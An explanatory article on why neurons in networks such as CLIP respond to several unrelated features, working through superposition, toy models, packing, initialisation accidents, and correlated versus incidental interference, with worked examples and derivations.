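# When two shapes activate the same neuron: telling a real concept from a dataset-specific shortcut

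## What does it mean when two shapes activate the same neuron?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number for the input, called its activation. Researchers have long tried to work out what single neurons stand for by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and looking for what they have in common. For some neurons, these inputs all share a recognizable feature, such as a curve or a dog's snout. For many others, the inputs fall into two or more groups that few people would put together.

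A neuron that activates for two shapes may be responding to a property they share, in which case it should also respond to new inputs with that property. Or the shapes may have nothing in common except that they activate the neuron, and any prediction about new inputs based on a shared property will fail. The activations that led the researcher to the neuron can look the same in both cases.

### A neuron for squares, circles and pink

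Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, found a neuron of this kind in CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021 and many later systems use to process images. CLIP converts images and captions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers of the same length. Training brings the two embeddings close together when an image and caption match. CLIP recognises single objects well but mixes up the attributes of different objects. When CLIP was given a picture of a red square and a green circle with the prompt "a green square", a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the match covered both objects. Researchers call this the binding problem, and Aravindan and colleagues suspected that neurons responding to several things at once caused it.

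To find such neurons, they generated 500 simple images, each with one to five objects. Each object was a circle, triangle, square, pentagon or hexagon, in one of six colours and one of five positions, which makes sixteen features in all. They recorded 24,576 neurons, 1,024 in each of CLIP's 24 blocks. For every neuron, they ranked the images by activation, kept the top 30 and counted how often each feature occurred in them. They then divided each count by the total to get sixteen shares, a₁ to a₁₆. The entropy of these shares, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, is low when a few features make up most of the count, so a low-entropy neuron is selective.

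Neuron 563 in block 16 was selective for squares, circles and the colour pink. Maps of its activation across the image showed high values when circles or squares were present, and low values everywhere in an image with only a triangle. A neuron in block 22 responded most to circles, pentagons and objects in the middle of the image.

Aravindan and colleagues then tested whether features that overlap more in their neurons are also confused more often. For each pair of features, they computed an overlap score over the 1,000 most selective neurons. Pairs with higher scores had embeddings that were closer together, and more of those embeddings were nearest to the centre of the wrong feature's cluster. The researchers described the link as "a weak correlation".

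The score is weak evidence that two features share neurons, because it only adds the features' shares. Suppose circles have a share of 0.3 in one neuron and squares have none, while the reverse is true in a second neuron. The score is 0.6. If each shape instead has a share of 0.15 in both neurons, the score is still 0.6, even though the shapes now share two neurons instead of none. A high score means that both features are prominent among the selective neurons, but not necessarily in the same ones.

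*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) offers another account of the confused objects. The researchers found that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one part for each object, and that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the embeddings) can recover which objects the scene contains. The embedding therefore contains the information about which colour goes with which shape. They attribute the failure to the complicated way CLIP combines an object's colour and shape to form its part of the embedding. The rule varies from one colour and shape combination to the next, which probably keeps the image side and the text side from learning the same rule.

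Overlap does seem to matter in a different model. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traces errors in Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, to interference between partly overlapping representations. The task was to find, for example, a green T among green Ls and red Ts. But overlap that causes mistakes can still reflect a real shared property, as it does when a green T and a green L overlap because both are green.

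### Five shapes in two neurons

In CLIP nobody knows the full list of features or how the training images relate them, so a smaller example helps, one in which everything is known. It needs a few more terms. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a circle". A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activations of the whole layer are the sum

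h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent more than two features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks trained on artificial data. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1. When a network had five features and two dimensions, and each feature was absent 90% of the time, the five directions settled into a pentagon. The next section explains why training favours such arrangements.

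We call the five features circle, triangle, star, cross and square, and assume the pentagon is regular. These names are only labels, since each feature occurs independently of the others.

| Shape | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading when only a circle is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 36° | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Triangle | 108° | −0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Star | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.81 |
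| Cross | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 |
| Square | 324° | 0.81 | −0.59 | 0.31 |

The two neuron columns give the activations when only that shape is present, at full strength. Circle and square both have 0.81 on neuron 1, and every other shape has a negative value. The data contain no connection between circles and squares, but a researcher who looked only at neuron 1 would label it "circle or square" and look for one. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that when features are independent and do not interact in the process that generates the data, one can confidently say that a neuron combining them is mixing unrelated things.

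The last column of the table shows interference, which occurs when one feature affects the reading of another because their directions overlap. The reading for a shape is the sum of the layer's activations, each multiplied by that shape's corresponding value. When a circle is present and a square is not, the reading for square is still 0.81 × 0.81 + 0.59 × (−0.59) = 0.31. A later layer can remove an error of this size by subtracting a small amount from every reading and setting negative results to zero.

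Two shapes at once are harder to identify. A triangle and a cross together give activations of (−0.62, 0), which produce readings of 0.19 for triangle, 0.19 for cross and 0.62 for star, the absent shape. The geometry alone causes this false detection, which is roughly what Aravindan and colleagues had in mind for CLIP.

The table also shows that a single neuron can be misleading about overlap. On neuron 1, circle and square look nearly identical, while triangle is on the opposite side of zero. Yet circle's interference with both square and triangle is 0.31, because neuron 2 separates circle from square and brings circle and triangle together. This toy network also doesn't fix the angle of the pentagon. Rotating it 36 degrees clockwise gives circle a value of 1 on neuron 1 and square a value of only 0.31. The overlaps between shapes don't change, but the apparent "circle or square" neuron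 becomes a circle neuron.

### Superposition is one cause of polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons and credits work from 2017 with popularising it. The 2017 work gave the example of a neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies. Neuroscientists call similar behaviour in the brain mixed selectivity. These terms describe the observed responses without explaining their cause.

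Superposition is a proposed cause of polysemantic neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoding procedure can still read each of them back to a stated accuracy. A network with more features than neurons will have polysemantic neurons, so superposition implies polysemanticity. People often make the reverse inference, which is unsound. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024), a post written against that inference, gives three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

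A neuron can respond to two features because their directions, though at right angles to each other, do not line up with the neurons. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The features still do not interfere with each other, and rotating back recovers them fully. Chan gives an example in which this kind of mixing is useful. A network that must multiply two numbers can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, so it may have neurons that track x + y. Someone who tested such a neuron with one number at a time would see it respond to a large x and also to a large y, and might call it polysemantic. One could equally say that x + y is the natural feature and that the tester started with the wrong list of features.

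Another possibility is that a feature does not correspond to a direction. A moderate activation might represent one thing and a very high activation another, so a researcher who expects a single meaning that grows stronger will see a mixture. Chan points to InceptionV1, an older image classifier, in which multiplying one layer's activations by a constant changed their meaning for later layers.

Chan's last case is a code with no meaningful features. For example, a network could number 32 inputs and store each number in binary across five neurons. The neuron for the third digit would be on for sixteen inputs, which need not have anything in common. He doubts that ordinary training produces the extreme versions found in theoretical work, but something similar could appear when a network has to memorise a lot of data with no pattern.

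Chan concedes that he has no clear demonstration of polysemantic neurons without superposition in a real model, and he thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of what researchers see. Even so, any particular neuron could be polysemantic for another reason. Two years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause.

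The point about rotation applies to neuron 563 because of where it was recorded. Many researchers use "neuron" only for a unit whose value has just passed through a non-linear function, as *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) does. Such a function acts on each unit separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single units. Aravindan and colleagues instead recorded the linear output that comes afterwards, which the network adds to a running total shared by all its blocks. No operation on that total treats one coordinate differently from another, so we would expect a coordinate there to mix features such as squares, circles and pink even if every feature had its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Neuron 563 may well respond to several features,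 but that gives little support to the claim that CLIP stores them in superposition.

### Five explanations and two datasets

Setting superposition against its alternatives does not quite answer the question about circles and squares. One also wants to know why these two features, out of all those a network might represent, ended up with a high value on the same neuron. There are five main possibilities:

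- Circles and squares may have a shared property that the neuron tracks, so that a new shape with the same property would activate it too.
- The sharing may be a shortcut, a regularity that links the two shapes in the training data, predicts well there and fails when the data change.
- It may be packing: the shapes are unrelated, but space is short and they rarely occur together, so putting both on one dimension costs little.
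- It may be an initialisation accident, in which the random starting weights favoured both shapes on one neuron and training kept them there, although there was room for separate dimensions.
- It may be a test-set artefact, an apparent meaning that comes from the researcher's choice of examples.

It is easy to dismiss a shared property too early, because shapes that seem unrelated may be alike in a way the researcher hasn't considered. Among the five shapes in the CLIP study, for instance, only circles and squares look the same after a quarter turn, though there is no evidence that neuron 563 tracks this. The shared property may also be superficial. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looks at neurons in language models that seem to respond to several concepts, and argues that in some cases the inputs just contain the same word in different senses, such as "bank" meaning a lender or the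 side of a river. A measure of polysemantic behaviour that ignores spelling will count such a neuron as mixing concepts.

The initialisation accident is perhaps the least intuitive item on the list. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed with theory and experiments that chance can assign several features to the same neuron at the start. Training can then strengthen the overlap rather than separate the features, even when the network has ample neurons for all of them.

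More than one explanation can hold at once. In the pentagon, shapes share dimensions because there are too few neurons. But if the five features are equally common and equally important, circle sits next to square rather than star because of the random starting weights, not because of anything in the data.

This judgement depends on two datasets, and either can mislead: the training set the network learned from, and the test set a researcher uses to find out what a neuron does. The two may look nothing alike, and for CLIP they differ enormously. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes a training set of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, collected using 500,000 search queries with up to 20,000 pairs for each. If squares and circles appear in similar pictures in the training set (as buttons on a screen, for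 example), the neuron may have learned a pattern specific to that collection rather than a fact about shapes. Such a shortcut is a flaw in what the network learned, and it exists whether or not anyone examines the neuron.

The 500 test images can also make a neuron look more or less strange than it is. They contain no faces, lettering or road signs. If neuron 563 responds mainly to road signs, and to squares and circles only because they resemble them, these images could not reveal it. Aravindan and colleagues similarly say that the neurons without any clear pattern probably prefer features that are rare or missing in their images. Every object in the set has a colour, so even a neuron that doesn't respond to colour will have some colours among its top 30 images, and one may appear most often by chance. The activation maps do suggest some real response to pink and red, but they come from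 the same small collection of drawings.

Most of this uncertainty disappears in the pentagon example, because whoever builds it also creates the data. The features are independent, which rules out a shared property or a shortcut, and there are five features for two neurons, so at least one neuron must respond to several features. For neuron 563, we don't know the regularities in the training data or how many features the network has to fit into its neurons, so all five explanations remain possible.

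## Why would a network put unrelated shapes on one neuron?

The pentagon in which circle and square share neuron 1 comes from a network with a simple task. It has to squeeze a list of features into a smaller number of neurons and then reproduce the list. The input x holds the strengths of n features. A matrix W turns them into m activations, h = Wx, with m smaller than n. Column i of the matrix, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Elhage and colleagues then read the features back with the same matrix, transposed:

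x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves all others as they are. The bias b is a learned constant for each output. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, so this matrix holds every overlap between features. To copy every input perfectly, WᵀW would need ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is impossible when there are more features than neurons.

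Training adjusts W and b to reduce a squared error in which each feature counts according to its importance Iᵢ. Added up over all training inputs, the loss is

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one demonstration, a network had two neurons for five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, meaning nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The features have no meaning that could relate some of them to each other, so the change must come from how often they occur.

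A single number measures how much of a dimension feature i gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has Dᵢ = 1. Two features in opposite directions have 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. In the pentagon, circle has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two shapes. The squared overlaps add up to about 1 + 0.2 + 1.3 = 2.5, so circle gets 2/5 of a dimension. The five shapes' shares add up to 2, the number of neurons available.

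In a larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, the values of Dᵢ clustered at a few fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model. Dᵢ is also a poor measure of how much harm the sharing does. Most of the overlap in circle's sum is negative, and the ReLU removes negative interference entirely when only one shape is present.

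### One neuron for two shapes

The smallest network with more features than neurons has two features and one neuron. Suppose a circle and a square each appear independently with probability p. When a shape appears, its strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both shapes are equally important.

One solution is to use the neuron only for circles, so that the output for circle is always right. The network's best output for square is then a constant equal to square's average strength, p/2. The mean squared error is the variance of square's strength, p/3 − p²/4.

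The other solution uses no bias; circles raise the activation and squares lower it. The activation is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) for circle and ReLU(−h) for square. When only one shape appears, both outputs are correct. A circle of strength 0.7 gives an activation of 0.7 and outputs of 0.7 and 0, while a square of strength 0.7 gives −0.7 and outputs of 0 and 0.7. Errors occur only when the shapes appear together. For example, a circle of strength 0.7 and a square of strength 0.4 give an activation of 0.3 and outputs of 0.3 and 0. Each output is off by 0.4, the strength of the weaker shape. The weaker strength squared averages 1/6, so the two squared errors together average 1/3. Since both shapes appear with probability p², the expected loss is p²/3.

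Sharing is therefore cheaper when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means p < 4/7.

If each shape appears in a tenth of the inputs, leaving one out causes about nine times as much error as putting both on one neuron. If each appears in a hundredth, it causes about a hundred times as much. This is because leaving out squares causes an error every time a square appears, while sharing a neuron causes one only when a square and a circle appear together. If both shapes become half as common, squares appear half as often, but squares and circles appear together only a quarter as often.

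The benefit of sharing depends on the ReLU. Without it, a lone circle of strength 0.7 would also produce −0.7 as the output for square. The loss from sharing would then be 2p/3, more than the loss from leaving square out, however rare the shapes are. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that a purely linear version of their network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

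The figure of 4/7 is specific to this example. In a similar example where features are either fully present or absent, Shi and colleagues find that sharing does better than a network that always outputs zero for the missing feature when p is below 1/2. If that network outputs the feature's average instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. The calculation also compares only two hand-picked solutions, and training may find others. But Elhage and colleagues got similar results when they trained networks of this size across a wide range of frequencies, with the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. The second feature was missing, had the neuron to itself or shared it, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes, and sharing required the features to be sparse.

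### Dividing up the dimensions

A network with many features of unequal importance has to divide a limited number of dimensions among them. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues call Dᵢ a feature's capacity. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the total across features cannot exceed the number of neurons. At the lowest possible loss, giving slightly more capacity to any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount, because otherwise moving capacity from one feature to another would reduce it further. A feature gets a full dimension to itself if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount, and it gets no capacity if even the first small addition would reduce the loss by less.

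Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is the average of x⁴ once a feature x has been scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. If k is 3 or less, each feature gets a full dimension or none. If k is above 3, features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2c/(k − 1) and c, where c is a cut-off that depends on the number of neurons.

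Suppose a feature is nonzero with probability p, and is then equally likely to be +a or −a. Its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing a neuron requires p to be below 1/3. The rarer the features are, the more they can differ in importance and still share. At p = 0.1, the most important feature that shares can be up to 4.5 times as important as the least, and at p = 0.01 the factor is about 50.

The theory determines how much of a dimension each feature gets, but not which features share dimensions. In the squaring network, the loss depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and on the features' capacities. Two arrangements with the same lengths and capacities therefore have the same loss, even if circle overlaps with square in one and with triangle in the other.

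### Shapes that never occur together

The two-shape example has so far assumed that the shapes appear independently of each other, and its results change a lot when they don't. The table below also includes a third solution, in which both shapes push the neuron in the same direction and the network outputs the average of their strengths for each shape. It gives the loss for each solution when the shapes are independent, when they never appear in the same input, and when they always appear together with unrelated strengths.

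| Use of the neuron | Independent | Never together | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shape only, average guess for the other | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Both shapes, opposite directions | p²/3 | 0 | p/3 |
| Both shapes, same direction | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 | p/12 |

If the shapes never appear together, the network can put them in opposite directions without adding error, however common they are. If they always appear together, opposite directions work poorly, and merging the two into one direction adds the least error. The network then loses the difference between them but keeps their combined strength.

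Results from larger toy networks are consistent with this. Elhage and colleagues created correlated features, which were all present or absent together within a set, and anticorrelated features, only one of which could be present at a time. With two neurons and two correlated pairs, the network represented the features in each pair at right angles, so they did not interfere. With two anticorrelated pairs, the features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. Three correlated pairs were too many to keep at right angles, so the features in each pair lay side by side. As the features became more common, these pairs merged one after another into single directions.

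Another network had ten neurons for two sets of ten correlated features. Within each set, the features were nearly at right angles to one another, so almost all the overlap was between features from different sets. If the sets were parts of animals and parts of buildings, as in the researchers' illustration, fur might overlap with windows but hardly with ears.

Circles and squares may share a neuron because they never occur together, though most people would guess that the network has learned some association between them. If each training picture contained only one shape, the network could put both on one neuron without causing errors. The neuron would then reflect a fact about the training data, that the two shapes exclude each other, but this gives no reason to expect a common property. Sharing can also follow a real positive correlation, as the merged pairs show, so a researcher can't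 tell from the overlap alone whether the shapes occur together or exclude each other.

Training several networks and checking whether the same features share a neuron each time can't reliably show that the features are related. Elhage and colleagues considered this test and identified the problem. Random groupings would differ between networks, so the test would expose them. But correlations in the data strongly influence the groupings, so two unrelated shapes could share a neuron in many networks merely because they rarely appear in the same picture.

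In the lowest-loss solution for rare, independent shapes, circles give the neuron a positive activation and squares a negative one, so a researcher who collects the inputs with the highest activations would see only circles. Both shapes can activate the neuron strongly only if they have the same sign on it, and then the network confuses them unless another neuron tells them apart, as neuron 2 does in the pentagon. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the two-feature case without a bias exactly and found such a "confused feature" solution, which occurs when both features are common and important, even if they are independent. The table suggests this is because, without a bias, the network can only output zero for a shape it leaves out, which gives a loss of p/3. Merging the shapes therefore always gives a lower loss than leaving one out, and above p = 4/7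 it also gives a lower loss than opposite directions.

### Which shapes become neighbours

Suppose the five shapes are statistically alike, meaning that swapping the names of any two would not change the distribution of the data or the importance of any feature. If a trained network places circle next to square but not star in the pentagon, exchanging the directions and biases of square and star makes star circle's neighbour instead. The new network makes the same errors as the old one, but with square and star swapped. Because the two shapes are statistically alike, the average loss is exactly the same.

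Five shapes can go around a pentagon in twelve different ways, not counting rotations and reflections, and all twelve are equally good solutions. The random starting weights determine which one training reaches. If those weights don't favour any shape, each of the other four shapes is equally likely to be one of circle's two neighbours, so circle and square will be neighbours in half of the pentagons that training produces. Finding them side by side in one network therefore gives no information about circles and squares.

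Real features are never exactly alike, and even a small difference can make one arrangement slightly better than another, so the choice of neighbours may not be entirely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues made one of five features rarer or more common than the rest, and the pentagon stretched to give the more common feature more room. When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out. But the other four features were still interchangeable, so which of them stood next to the unusual one was as arbitrary as before. Training also doesn't always find the best arrangement. With only two neurons it often got stuck in a worse one, and the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the best result. A slight statistical preference for one pair of neighbours could easily go unnoticed in a single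 training run.

Rotating the pentagon changes what neuron 1 appears to respond to. A clockwise turn of 72 degrees, for instance, makes it look like a "circle or triangle" neuron. The rotation doesn't change the output, because the hidden layer of the toy network has no nonlinearity of its own. The output therefore depends on W only through WᵀW, and for any rotation matrix O, (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW.

If the hidden layer has its own nonlinearity, a rotation changes the output, so it makes sense to ask which features a neuron responds to. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, many neurons came to represent a single feature. Others still represented several, and this became more common as the features became sparser. In a related network, trained to compute the absolute values of its inputs, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights.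 Nearly all the highest activations of such a neuron would come from its main feature, and the others would show up only at lower activations. But exchanging two statistically similar shapes still gives an equally good network, so the nonlinearity doesn't make the pairing of circle with square meaningful.

### Accidents of the starting weights

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which no feature has to share a neuron. Their post *Incidental polysemanticity* details the mechanism behind their 2024 paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* The network resembles the toy model above but has no biases and at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n). Each training input contains exactly one feature, at full strength. The loss also penalizes the sum of the absolute activations. For a direction of fixed length, this sum is smallest when the direction lies along a single neuron,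 so the penalty favors representing each feature with one neuron.

At the start of training, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Reducing the error pushes each weight up in proportion to its current size, while the penalty pushes it down at a constant rate. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and those below it shrink. The threshold rises during training until the feature has weight on only one neuron, usually the one where its initial weight was largest.

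The features barely affect one another in the early stages, so nothing prevents two of them from heading for the same neuron. The probability that a given pair has its largest starting weights on the same neuron is 1/m. What happens next depends on the signs:

- If the two weights have the same sign, each feature also triggers the other's output. The error pushes both weights down, and at least one of the features loses the neuron.
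- If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, and both features stay.

In the second case, giving each feature its own neuron would not change the loss, so training leaves the features on the same neuron even when many others are unused.

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs. We should therefore expect about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

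neurons with two features. Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 shared neurons for the smallest network and 4 for the largest, which has sixteen neurons for every feature. The counts followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 turned out to be fairly accurate.

A commenter on the post suspected that the result depended heavily on the training data, in which two features never occur together. If they sometimes did, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and the commenter predicted that enough such examples and enough training would probably eliminate shared neurons. The researchers replied that most unrelated features very rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. The two-shape calculation supports both sides to some extent. When features are independent, sharing a neuron adds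 an error of p²/3 and using separate neurons adds none, so there is always some pressure to separate them, but it is tiny for rare features.

The commenter also asked why the penalty was necessary, since without it neurons would presumably mix even more features. Lecomte and colleagues agreed, but replied that one could then rotate the hidden layer freely, as in the pentagon, so asking how many features a single neuron represents would mean little. They acknowledge that networks in practice seldom use this kind of penalty and that other causes, such as nonlinear activation functions, usually make single neurons special. In the later paper, Lecomte et al. report that noise in the neurons can produce the same kind of accident. Shi and colleagues, writing in September 2026, accept the mechanism but call the settings used to establish it stylised.

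For circles and squares, the more serious gap is again the sign. The accidents in these experiments give one feature a positive activation and the other a negative one, so they don't produce a neuron that both shapes activate strongly. The post suggests that two features could share a neuron with the same sign without harm if they never occur in the same context, because later parts of the network could use the context to tell which one is present. That is plausible for a large network, but the experiments did not test it.

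There is separate evidence that networks with the same size, data and loss can differ in how many features their neurons mix, depending on where training starts. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compares two ways of getting neurons that respond to one feature each: penalizing activations and starting training with negative biases. The negative biases change only the starting point, not the loss. Yet they produced neurons about as selective as those of the best network trained with the penalty, with a lower error on the task.

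Adding neurons also relieves packing much sooner than it makes accidents rare. If features overlap only because space is short, a layer with one neuron per feature has room to separate them all. The expected number of accidents falls below one only when the number of neurons, m, exceeds n²/4, where n is the number of features. For 10,000 features, that is about 25 million neurons.

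## When does a shared dimension reflect real structure?

Unrelated features can end up on the same neuron because of packing or chance in the starting weights. Features can also overlap because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of overlap incidental interference and the second structural interference. For instance, marine biology and abstract algebra may share dimensions only because they almost never appear in the same text, while the days of the week may share dimensions because the network has to represent their order. Someone trying to understand the network would want to undo the incidental sharing, but would lose information by undoing the structural sharing.

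### Rock, paper, scissors and a coin

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate structural interference with five features in three dimensions:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.50 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in the plane of the first two neurons. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along the third. Features interfere only with other features of the same game. A method that returns only a list of five directions omits this grouping.

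To recover the grouping, Ivanov and colleagues use the matrix F = WWᵀ, which has one row and one column for each neuron and doesn't depend on the order of the features. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its length and direction. An eigenspace is a line, plane or larger subspace in which only the length changes, by the same factor (the eigenvalue) for every vector. F has two eigenspaces here, the plane of the hand game, with eigenvalue 3/2, and the line of the coin, with eigenvalue 2. The spectral measure of a feature gives the fraction of its squared length in each eigenspace. Rock lies entirely in the plane, and heads lies entirely on the line.

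The spectral measure therefore detects which features share a subspace, but not whether they are related. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks on 1,024 equally rare and equally important features, with no relationships built in. The networks used nearly all their capacity. The researchers prove that a network using exactly all of its capacity must place each feature in a single eigenspace, and their theory covers the triangles and opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues had found. So three unrelated features can form the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors, with the same eigenvalue.

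The triangle doesn't show which of rock, paper and scissors beats which. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, but its overlap with each is −0.5. Swapping the names of paper and scissors would reverse the rule without changing any overlap. Ivanov and colleagues describe incidental interference as sharing between features that rarely or never occur together. Heads and tails fit that description, since they never occur on the same toss, but we call the coin's geometry structural because we already know what a coin is.

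The method requires the features' directions but not their names. In the toy model, these directions are the columns of W, but in a trained language model someone has to find them first. The measure can also group too many features together. If we add a second coin on a fourth neuron, its line also has eigenvalue 2, so all four coin features fall in one eigenspace even though the two coins don't interfere. We then have to examine the overlaps within the group to separate the coins. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they have verified the full use of capacity only in toy models, and that nobody has directly measured whether features in larger models settle into single eigenspaces.

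### When interference helps

Since the directions alone can't separate related from unrelated features, one also has to know how the features occur in the data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used realistic data for which this is known. They selected the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after excluding prepositions and other common words such as "the". Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation.

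A feature here is the presence of a word, so the full list of features is known, and anyone can compute how often two of them occur together. The network is the toy model from the previous section, with fewer neurons than words. Its output for word i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all words other than i. The first term is the signal, which comes from the word itself. The sum is the interference, which comes from the other words in the sample. If the words are unrelated, interference is noise, which the network filters out with the ReLU and a negative bias.

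Correlated features, by contrast, can share a neuron without error. Suppose circles and squares always appear together, at full strength, and the network gives both a weight of 0.71 on a single neuron. The output for circle is then 0.5 from the circle itself plus 0.5 from the square, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Two separate neurons would be equally accurate but would need larger weights, whose squares would add up to 2 instead of 1.

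The same holds for many features if they vary together in a small number of ways. A linear network (one without the ReLU) with m neurons does best by keeping the first m principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. If these directions capture all the variation, the signal supplies a fixed fraction of each feature's deviation from its average, and the interference supplies the rest. In real text, they capture only part of the variation, and the remainder produces errors. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of these errors, so a network can use constructive interference and filtering at once.

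Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, favours the constructive solution. Filtering requires each feature's direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features represented. With the principal components, they add up to the number of neurons. For 10,000 words and 1,000 neurons, the total is about 10,000 with filtering and 1,000 with the principal components. Having very few neurons for the number of features also favours the constructive solution, because the network then gains most from variation that many features share.

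Prieto and colleagues first tested this on twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, like the months. With fewer than six neurons, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as the linear network did. Starting at six, enough for one neuron per pair of features, it switched to pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so interpreting an arrangement requires considering both the data and the training objective, as Shi and colleagues also conclude in their survey.

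### December, Christmas and the circle of months

In the Wikipedia experiment, a network with 200 neurons placed words in clusters that matched categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened when the network had 800 neurons and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Networks trained on a different collection of web text also formed clusters.

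In a network with 1,000 neurons, the weights arranged the twelve months in a circle. The data has the same structure. January appears near February and December more often than near August, and the main directions of variation in the data also place the months in a circle. No month was at right angles to all the others in the network, yet a linear decoder trained on the network's activations explained 98% of the variation in whether each month was present.

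The network represented words such as "Christmas" and "summer" in directions similar to those of the months they occur with. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was 0.2 instead of the correct 1. In real samples, words such as "December" added to this output, and interference improved it in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months doesn't produce a false "Christmas".

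The network depended even more on context for rarer words. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in real samples, but hardly at all when each appeared alone. It is less clear how much of the vocabulary works this way. In a network with 800 neurons, a linear decoder was good enough only for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear one. Words that need a non-linear decoder can still get help from context, as "Beatles" does, so these counts don't measure how common constructive interference is.

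*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) also supports the link between co-occurrence and geometry. It proves that if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, then word embeddings learned from how often words occur near each other must place the months on circles. The predicted shapes matched the internal representations of large language models.

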